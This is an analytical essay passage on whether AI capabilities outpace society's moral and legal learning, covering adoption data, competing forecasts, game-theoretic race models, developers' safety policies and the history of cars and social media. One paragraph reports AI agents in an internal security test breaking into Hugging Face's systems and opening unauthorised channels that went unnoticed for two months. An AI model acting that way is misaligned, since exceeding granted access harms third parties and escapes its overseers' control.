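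More recent figures suggest that use is still growing. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4%. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is a rough guide to diffusion, though, because a few heavy users can account for much of it.

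### The speed of effects and of law

AI's effects on the whole economy have been much slower to appear. Todd, who thinks people underestimate AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's effect on labour productivity as uncertain. Radiology shows how wrong a prediction based on AI's capabilities can be. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic in the United States has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs many more radiologists than it did then.

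An AI law can take one year or several to go from proposal to effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first bans applied almost four years later, in February 2025. California was quicker with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. During that year, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 24% to about 41%.

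These numbers have no common unit, so subtracting one from another would not show how far behind the law is. A higher score in mathematics may not require a new law. The comparison does show that even a quick legislature has to write rules for models that developers will have replaced by the time the rules apply.

### The case for a century in a decade

Some writers think all four speeds will soon rise together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

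Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By their estimate, the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and the models become about ten times cheaper to run at a given level of ability. The number of AI "researchers" that companies could run therefore grows by a factor of

2.5 × 10 = 25 per year

At first this growth would hardly show. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do. At these rates it would match them in about 17 months, and a year after that total research effort would be 13 times as large. The 1% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare before large effects appear. In a summary of the paper, they say they would still expect very rapid progress even if AI did not improve itself and companies stopped scaling up computing power.

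They then imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. They worry that technology would speed up while people would not. It would be as if history had moved at its normal pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

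The same arithmetic applies to moral learning. Doctors needed about fifteen years to agree on criteria for brain death. If technology had moved ten times as fast while their debate took just as long, 150 years' worth of inventions would have arrived before they agreed.

The weak point in this argument is the step from research effort to technological progress. Twenty-five times as many researchers will not make a cell culture grow 25 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and faster in mathematics and computer science. The results on research skill also suggest that AI cannot yet do all of a researcher's work, especially choosing what to study.

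In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar case about politics. He writes that models which could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now produce most of the code at the leading AI developers. If the trend continues for another year or two, he expects something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei sells AI, so he benefits when people believe it is powerful. But Todd's comparison gives some reason to take his forecast seriously, since the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and most other groups expected slower progress than there was.

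Amodei thinks some things won't speed up by themselves. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he fears that a surge in AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some slow tests. In his account, many of AI's dangers can arrive without the institutional approval that its benefits often have to wait for.

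### The case that people set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so the word allows for enormous effects. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both of these from adoption and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that AI changes society only when it has passed through all of them.

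This view is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, so high test scores do not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say the view would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. For example, a new drug would still have to go through trials on patients, however good its design.

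In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position after a year and a half of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They do not treat every bottleneck as a safeguard and, like Amodei, ask whether drug testing could be made faster.

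Both camps accept that clinical trials limit the pace of medicine and that this limit could change. They disagree about how much of life has similar bottlenecks, and whether much more capable AI would get around them. The lack of large economic effects so far does not settle the disagreement, because both views predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little economic effect until AI can replace human researchers.

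According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor also held that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because developers learn from its use. This part of their "normal technology" argument looks weaker than the rest. It is plausible for a robot that has to work in strangers' kitchens, but much less so for mathematics or coding, where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise without customers. *Lab vs. Life* also mentions the suggestion that a superhuman coder might acquire general skills that let it advance in other areas with little feedback.

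Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points out that a slow change can still be unlike anything before it. Moral learning depends on how unfamiliar a question is as well as how quickly it arrives. Doctors took years to settle the question of brain death because they lacked a concept for it.

### Uses that need nobody's permission

The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mostly to organisations. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, train its staff and consider who is liable for mistakes, whereas a teenager who wants to confide in a chatbot needs only a phone.

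Adoption data fit this distinction well. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that AI reached 28% of workers on the job in two years, while personal computers reached 25% in three. These rates are similar, and use at home accounts for much of AI's faster overall spread. Institutions seem to be adopting AI at roughly the speed the "normal technology" view predicts, while individuals have started using it without waiting for them.

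Measures of work also miss much of the morally important use of AI at home. Narayanan and Kapoor play down the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 by noting that this came to at most 3.5% of work hours. Counting hours is a sensible way to estimate AI's effect on productivity, but the count barely changes when someone spends five minutes asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, or when a child tells it something no adult knows.

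For private uses like these, society may fall behind even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are wrong about the coming century. The chatbots can already keep people talking, so their spread could outrun moral learning even with no further gain in capability. Halting the training of new models would leave the present ones on people's phones. But wide use also soon gives many people the direct experience that moral learning requires, and parents and teachers can start sharing what they observe right away.

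People may also get used to AI. Prospect's writer is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but worries about the word "normal", and Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to make a point about speed and control, but in ordinary speech, calling something normal suggests that it is acceptable. A practice can become common in a few years without anyone having decided that it is acceptable.

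### Systems that nobody outside has seen

A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, so this use doesn't depend on diffusion in the usual sense. Before Opus 5.5 came out, METR set out to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. National adoption surveys would not detect either effect.

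The compressed-progress argument is strongest for AI research within a company, which happens largely on computers, often gives quick results, and doesn't need an outside customer's agreement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it assumes that small, tidy tasks on one chip are a good guide to research at the largest companies. A company also has limited computing power and still needs people to decide which problems to use it on.

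Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that a company with a highly capable private model still has to persuade hospitals, courts and schools to use its products. But some uses require no persuasion. A model that finds weaknesses in software could harm a bank that has never adopted AI. Amodei writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he expects biological risks may soon follow. The slow pace of organisations offers little protection against such capabilities and may add to the danger, because the bank will also be slow to repair its systems.

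The public cannot learn from living with a system it does not know about. Until release, the moral questions fall to the company's staff, who work under pressure from rivals, and to any outsiders the company gives access. METR, for example, evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

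## Does competition shorten the time for reflection?

A company with a finished model can release it at once or hold it back while staff, outside testers and the public work out what it may do to people. The argument's second premise is that competition removes this choice. Companies have cut reviews short and have cited rivals when weakening their promises. It is less clear that competition left them no alternative, and in November 2026 a leading developer held new models back on its own.

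### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each have a new model and can either wait while people examine it or rush it out. If both wait, each gets 5 (the numbers here are invented). If both rush, each gets 2, because they share the same market but face more accidents and public anger. If only one rushes, it gets 7 and the one that waited gets −1.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
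| Developer waits | 5 | −1 |
| Developer rushes | 7 | 2 |

If its rival waits, a developer gets 7 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If its rival rushes, it gets 2 by rushing and −1 by waiting. Rushing is better in both cases, so both developers rush and get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Warning the developers about the dangers of haste would not help, since they already agree that it would be better if both waited.

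If a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers takes p from any developer that rushes, rushing alone brings 7 − p and rushing together brings 2 − p. If p is above 3, waiting is always better. With a penalty of 3.5, for example, a developer whose rival waits gets 3.5 by rushing and 5 by waiting, and a developer whose rival rushes gets −1.5 by rushing and −1 by waiting. If p is below 2, rushing is still always better.

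Between 2 and 3, each developer does best by matching the other. With a penalty of 2.5, rushing against a patient rival brings 4.5, which is less than 5, but waiting against a hasty one brings −1, which is worse than −0.5. The outcome then depends on trust. A developer that puts the chance of its rival waiting at q should wait if

q > 3 − p

With a penalty of 2.5, a developer will wait only if it thinks its rival probably will too, but with a penalty of 2.9, a one-in-ten chance that the rival will wait is enough. A rule that binds all developers could therefore work even if the penalty is too small to make them wait by itself, provided they can also reassure one another that they will wait.

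*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same dilemma in the race to build artificial general intelligence, but argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because the gains may be smaller than they look and racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the game above, a developer gets 7 only while its rival keeps waiting. If the rival would soon notice and follow, the choice is closer to one between 5 for waiting and 2 for racing.

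### Models of an AI race

Researchers have built more detailed models to find out what makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

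A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

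s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity both lower safety. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

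The table also shows that knowledge can raise the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's position is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, and its safety level equals that lead divided by e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead at full enmity (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 20%, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Closer races are more dangerous, and a close race is probably the more relevant case, because the leading AI companies now release comparable models within days of one another.

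Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a different conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, and they can hold each other to a safer pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, much as in the simple game with a penalty between 2 and 3.

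In this model, secrecy makes breaking a shared pace more tempting, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found the opposite because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react later. Developers make such choices again with every new AI model, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic. But openness helps in their model because firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and it would do less for firms that did not intend to pace themselves.

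### When regulating a race helps

A race does not always justify regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that either follow safety procedures or skip them. Teams that skip them work v times as fast but lose everything with probability r. Over time, teams copy the ones that do well.

When the final prize is close and large, everyone does better if all teams are careful, provided that

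r > 1 − 1/v

Careful behaviour spreads without any rule only if

r > 1 − 1/(3v)

The 3 comes from comparing what each kind of team wins. A careful team wins half the prize against another careful team and nothing against a careless one, for a total of half a prize. A careless team wins the whole prize against a careful team and half against another careless one, for a total of one and a half prizes, or three times as much.

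If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is enough to keep teams careful and regulation adds little. Between 33% and 78%, teams would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation does harm because it slows work that is worth the risk. Regulation helps over a wider range when there are more than two teams.

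If the final prize is far off, teams care more about what they earn along the way, and careful teams tend to prevail. Han and colleagues find that teams can then be too cautious, in which case welfare would rise if they took more risks. A regulator would have to know how close the prize is, and AI forecasters have been getting that wrong.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the public. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average benefit to the developers. A risk worth taking for two companies may not be worth taking for people who would bear the harm without sharing the prize. In the simple game, each developer gets 5 from waiting whether or not anyone uses the time to think.

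The models also assume that the players know what counts as a disaster, but moral learning is partly about finding that out. A company can weigh the cost of a data breach against the cost of delay, but it cannot weigh a wrong that people have not yet identified. Fudenberg and Koh come closest to including reflection, since their safety threshold can stand for institutional preparedness, but the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, developers can help people learn by sharing what they know, or hinder them by withholding it.

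A more serious gap is that developers may not bear the harm their mistakes cause. Restraint becomes stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a disaster would ruin both firms. But if children slowly come to prefer chatbots to friends, the developers may keep making money, perhaps more than before. The penalty in the simple game is close to zero for harms like this, so there is less reason to expect self-interested firms to wait than there is when they risk a catastrophe.

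People may also behave differently from the players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also added to the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

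The experimenters had predicted that people would take fewer unsafe steps at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect the choice. They found no evidence for either. In analyses they had not planned, players were considerably more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The result fits the idea that rivalry can make people pay less attention to risk. Unlike people who run companies, though, the players had no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to.

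### What happens to review inside companies

OpenAI is the best-known example of a company shortening its safety testing. In April 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers were getting days for work that used to take months. OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, so the amount of testing may not have fallen as much as the time spent on it. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and finding an unexpected one can take much longer.

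An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives some idea of how much longer. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how AI agents in an internal security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that the agents first opened unauthorised channels in May and that it noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. A review as short as METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 could easily miss a problem that takes two months to come to light.

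Testing more often can also leave less time for thought. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of its intervals for full assessments from three months to six, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Staff had been focusing on completing frequent tests at the expense of thorough tests and better methods.

Time pressure seems to affect ethical discussion in particular. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 academic and other sources on why people slow down when making software, in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*. Some of these sources describe projects in which people put technical work before ethical deliberation because they lacked time, or had too little time to involve the communities concerned. Reichel and colleagues also point out that programmers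 who write code by hand do much of their reflecting while they write. AI agents can now produce the code quickly, but people still take as long to reflect. Reflection therefore becomes a visible delay, which a manager in a hurry may be tempted to cut.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for this kind of pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company's formal ethical oversight has little influence on its decisions. He read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and coded them for matters such as whether reviewers could delay a product. All four companies had visible ethics structures, but he concluded that these had less authority than their visibility suggested.

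The evidence differs considerably between companies. At Google, Frimpong points to the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and to cuts in ethics teams. At OpenAI, he cites the departures of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. He finds that Meta often addressed problems after deployment when it could have done so during development. He finds less visible conflict at Microsoft, so his conclusion there rests more on the general pressure to deploy.

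This single-researcher, qualitative study of public documents cannot show that competition caused the weakening. Frimpong chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and had already faced public controversies over ethics or governance. He had no company under less pressure to compare them with, and no way to tell what the same managers would have done without rivals. Google might have dismissed its critics anyway. A better test would compare how long the same company spent reviewing similar models when a rival was about to release one and when no rival was.

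### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have been more explicit about competition in their written policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the most severe risks, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

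The conditions would prevent standards from simply falling to those of the most careless company, at least if OpenAI applied them strictly. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, probably while a rival's product was winning customers.

Anthropic has changed its position more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation, and PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

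Anthropic's reasoning is close to the second premise. It argues that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened, so expecting a race was enough for it to change its policy.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. It keeps two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such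 models can make that case, it will delay as needed to match their overall level of protection.

These promises make sense in the game where each side does best by matching the other. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution in close races.

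Statements like these are better evidence of cause than Frimpong's comparison, because the people who made the decision are giving their reasons. But those reasons are also convenient, since a company that wants to move fast to increase revenue can say that its rivals left it no choice, and outsiders cannot easily check.

Public support for a general slowdown is also hard to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the development of AI capabilities. Developers caught in a prisoner's dilemma would likely welcome a limit on everyone, but so would established firms that hope regulation will protect them from newcomers, as critics of the proposal have warned.

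### Competing to be safer

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push others to adopt it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy published safety techniques.

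There is some evidence that one company's safety measures can lead others to adopt similar ones. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI released the first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. More recently, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. According to Amodei, a White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may not have caused the later steps, however, because governments and researchers were asking all the companies for such measures.

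The history of these policies also counts against the idea. More companies wrote safety frameworks, but Anthropic later dropped the most demanding promise in its own, citing competition. Rivals can easily copy a framework, but a promise to stop is hard to keep and does little for the company that makes it unless others do the same.

Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence on others if it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, but considers its safety culture still inadequate and sees both benefits and drawbacks in the high quality of its models.

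Anthropic has since provided a stronger example. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that a leading developer can wait without first getting all the others to promise to do the same. It is too early to know how long the pause will last, or whether rivals will follow or take Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could also keep training new models and using them internally during the pause, and the public would learn little about them.

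Even a successful race to the top might do little for moral learning. Companies compete on qualities that customers, recruits or journalists notice. A bank may pay more for a model that keeps its data secure, and a parent may prefer a chatbot with good controls for children. But no customer can buy an extra year for parents in general to compare their experiences. Everyone would benefit from that year, including customers of companies that didn't wait, so no single company can charge for it. A company could also win on safety by testing its models better, yet release them just as quickly.

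### Would a monopolist or a state deliberate more?

If one owner controlled both firms in the simple game, it would wait, because waiting with both brings a combined payoff of 10, while rushing with one brings 6 and rushing with both brings 4. Economic research only partly supports the idea that a monopolist would move more slowly. Fernández Domingos and Han cite findings that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it.

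A monopolist that waits may also use the time for its own purposes. In the 1930s, engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, developed a telephone answering machine. According to the historian Mark Clark, managers held back magnetic recording because they feared that customers would use the telephone less if someone could record their calls. They had identified a real question about privacy, but they settled it in the company's interest without involving the public, who could not turn to a rival.

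Competition can help people learn in ways that a monopoly would not. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's faults, researchers who disagree with their employer can find work elsewhere, and users can compare products that treat them differently. A single developer would also increase the danger of value lock-in, which could leave a society with more time to reflect but without the power to act on what it learns. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists both lock-in and the concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI.

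A democratic state has some advantages over a private monopolist. It doesn't need to earn a profit from AI, and voters and legislators can demand explanations. But a state project may move the race to the international level, as happened with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would encourage secrecy, which would make robust public debate about the risks harder. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival.

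*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to build superintelligence or observe a moratorium on it, and argues that self-interest could lead them to the moratorium. Much depends on the size of the winner's advantage. If a country can lose the race safely and still do nearly as well as the winner, it has little reason to accept a serious risk of disaster to win. A government that expects losing to be ruinous will be harder to persuade, and is also the most likely to classify the evidence its citizens would need to disagree with it.

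## What happened when technologies spread before norms existed?

When nobody waits to adopt a technology, people learn about it by living with it. Americans took up cars in large numbers after 1908, but Congress did not make manufacturers responsible for car safety until 1966. Children took up social media from about 2006, and Australia began to enforce a minimum age of 16 in December 2025. People already had norms before either technology arrived, including firm views about who belonged in a street and which strangers a child should talk to, but cars and social media made those views hard to act on.

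### Who belonged in the street

| Date | The motor car in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1908 | Ford launches the Model T |
| 1912 | Kansas City becomes the first city to arrest jaywalkers |
| 1923 | Cincinnati votes on mechanical speed limiters |
| 1925 | Los Angeles begins to enforce a strict code for pedestrians |
| About 1930 | Most people accept that streets are mainly for cars |
| 1966 | Congress passes the federal safety law |
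| 1984 | New York becomes the first state to make adults wear seat belts |

Before cars, people crossed city streets wherever they liked, and children played in them. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes a common view around 1910 that a motorist who drove faster than a horse was solely responsible for any resulting harm. Law and court decisions largely reflected this view. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, and judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians. But people bought cars because they were faster than horses, so by this standard, using a car as its maker intended was a misuse of the street.

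Americans had about half a million motor vehicles in 1910 and more than nine million in 1920. Norton estimates that over 210,000 people died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Cities held "safety weeks" with posters of mothers holding limp children, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to the dead.

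In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a device that would cut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. The local motor trade paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected the proposal by about seven to one. Norton argues that the petition frightened the industry more than its defeat reassured it. Two-thirds of the police chiefs who answered a later survey also wanted speed limiters. Proposals to slow cars down would continue as long as people thought of cars as intruders.

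Car clubs and manufacturers therefore set out to change what people thought a street was for. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too simple to know how to walk in a city. In 1915 the New York Times called the word "a truly shocking name." By the early 1920s, Boy Scouts were handing cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a parade in New York a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

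The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. Around 1910, according to a car executive's later account, Chicago dealers withdrew their advertising from the Chicago Tribune until the paper treated them better. In the 1920s the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large manufacturers, sent newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents. It drew its own conclusions from the completed forms and sent these back as statistics. Before the first form came in, its spokesman had already announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. Norton found 119 articles using some form of "jaywalker" in five major newspapers through 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone.

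Los Angeles found a way to get pedestrians to obey traffic rules, which people there and in other cities had previously ignored. In 1924 a commission dominated by motoring interests hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, who drafted a new code. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcing it while radio stations explained it every night. Police then blew whistles at offenders in front of amused crowds. The club's leader, E. B. Lefferts, thought ridicule worked far better than anything else.

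The code became the basis for a national model ordinance in 1927–28, which car clubs and the industry promoted across the country. According to ITS International, the national version left out a rule that had let Los Angeles pedestrians stop cars by raising a hand.

The norm changed in about twenty years, but this is a poor example of moral learning. The children at greatest risk had little say, and the campaigners wanted to win the street for cars rather than find out which arrangement would do the least harm.

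Norton's evidence is stronger on what the industry intended than on how much it achieved. He acknowledges that he cannot prove that advertising money determined the views of the Cincinnati and Los Angeles papers, and that in Los Angeles those views may have matched the readers' own. The historian Scott Bottles argued that the public chose the car over the streetcar. Millions of people who were pedestrians in 1920 had bought cars by 1930, and the danger of fast cars can keep people off a street without any publicity. The industry probably hastened a change that mass ownership was already bringing about, and made sure that most of the new duties fell on pedestrians.

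Cars became entrenched afterwards. Norton (2008), in *What Are Streets For?*, the introduction to his book *Fighting Traffic*, says that many cities had to be destroyed and rebuilt to suit cars. Engineers could build fast urban roads only once people had accepted that streets were for driving. By 1930 there was a motor vehicle for every four or five Americans, and later suburbs placed homes, jobs and shops too far apart for walking. Restoring the old speed limits would then have stopped many residents from getting to work.

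### How cars became safer

Doctors were asking car manufacturers for padded dashboards and seat belts in the 1930s, and Ford sold both as options in 1956. But safety campaigns continued to concentrate on behaviour, and if crashes are blamed on careless people, there seems little reason to ask why a steering column goes through a driver's chest.

Ralph Nader attacked this emphasis in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised to him at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, some thirty years after the doctors' complaints.

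The first US federal standards required seat belts in new cars from 1968, well before most people wore them. About 14% of Americans in front seats wore belts in the early 1980s, before states began to require it, and about 90% did by the mid-2010s.

Federal figures show how the danger changed:

| Year | Deaths | Per 100 million miles driven | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24 | 12 |
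| 1937 | 38,000 | 14 | 29 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 | 26 |
| 2014 | 33,000 | 1.1 | 10 |

The two rates differ because people came to drive much further:

deaths per 100,000 people = (deaths per 100 million miles) × (miles driven per person) / 1,000

Between 1921 and 1966, Americans learned to make driving safer, but the amount they drove grew faster than safety improved. The risk of dying per mile fell to less than a quarter of its 1921 level. Over the same period, driving rose from about 500 miles per person a year to about 4,700, so the average American's risk of dying in traffic doubled.

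The effect of the 1966 law is harder to judge. Deaths per mile fell by an average of about 3.3% a year in the 45 years before it and 3.4% a year in the 48 years after it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks and that the standards had saved almost no lives. His view is hard to reconcile with later estimates from the federal road safety agency, which credits vehicle safety technology with saving about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The death rate had also risen from 4.9 per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966, so there was no guarantee that the long-term decline would continue without a new approach.

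By 1966 about 1.5 million people had already died on American roads. The new standards also did much more for people inside cars than for those outside them. Cars killed 4,808 pedestrians in 2002, according to University of Virginia (2006), and more than 7,000 in 2022. Some governments have relaxed their jaywalking rules, although this doesn't shorten the distance between people's homes and the shops. Kansas City dropped the offence in 2021, more than a century after its first arrests, and California has allowed people to cross outside crosswalks since 2023 when there is no immediate danger.

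### How thirteen became the age for social media

| Date | Social media and children |
|---|---|
| 1998 | US Congress passes a privacy law for children under 13 |
| 2006 | Facebook opens to anyone aged 13 or over |
| 2018 | 95% of American teenagers have access to a smartphone |
| 2021 | A former employee leaks Facebook's research on teenagers |
| November 2024 | Australia's parliament approves a minimum age of 16 |
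| December 2025 | The Australian law takes effect |
| Not yet | Parents and children agree on the right age |

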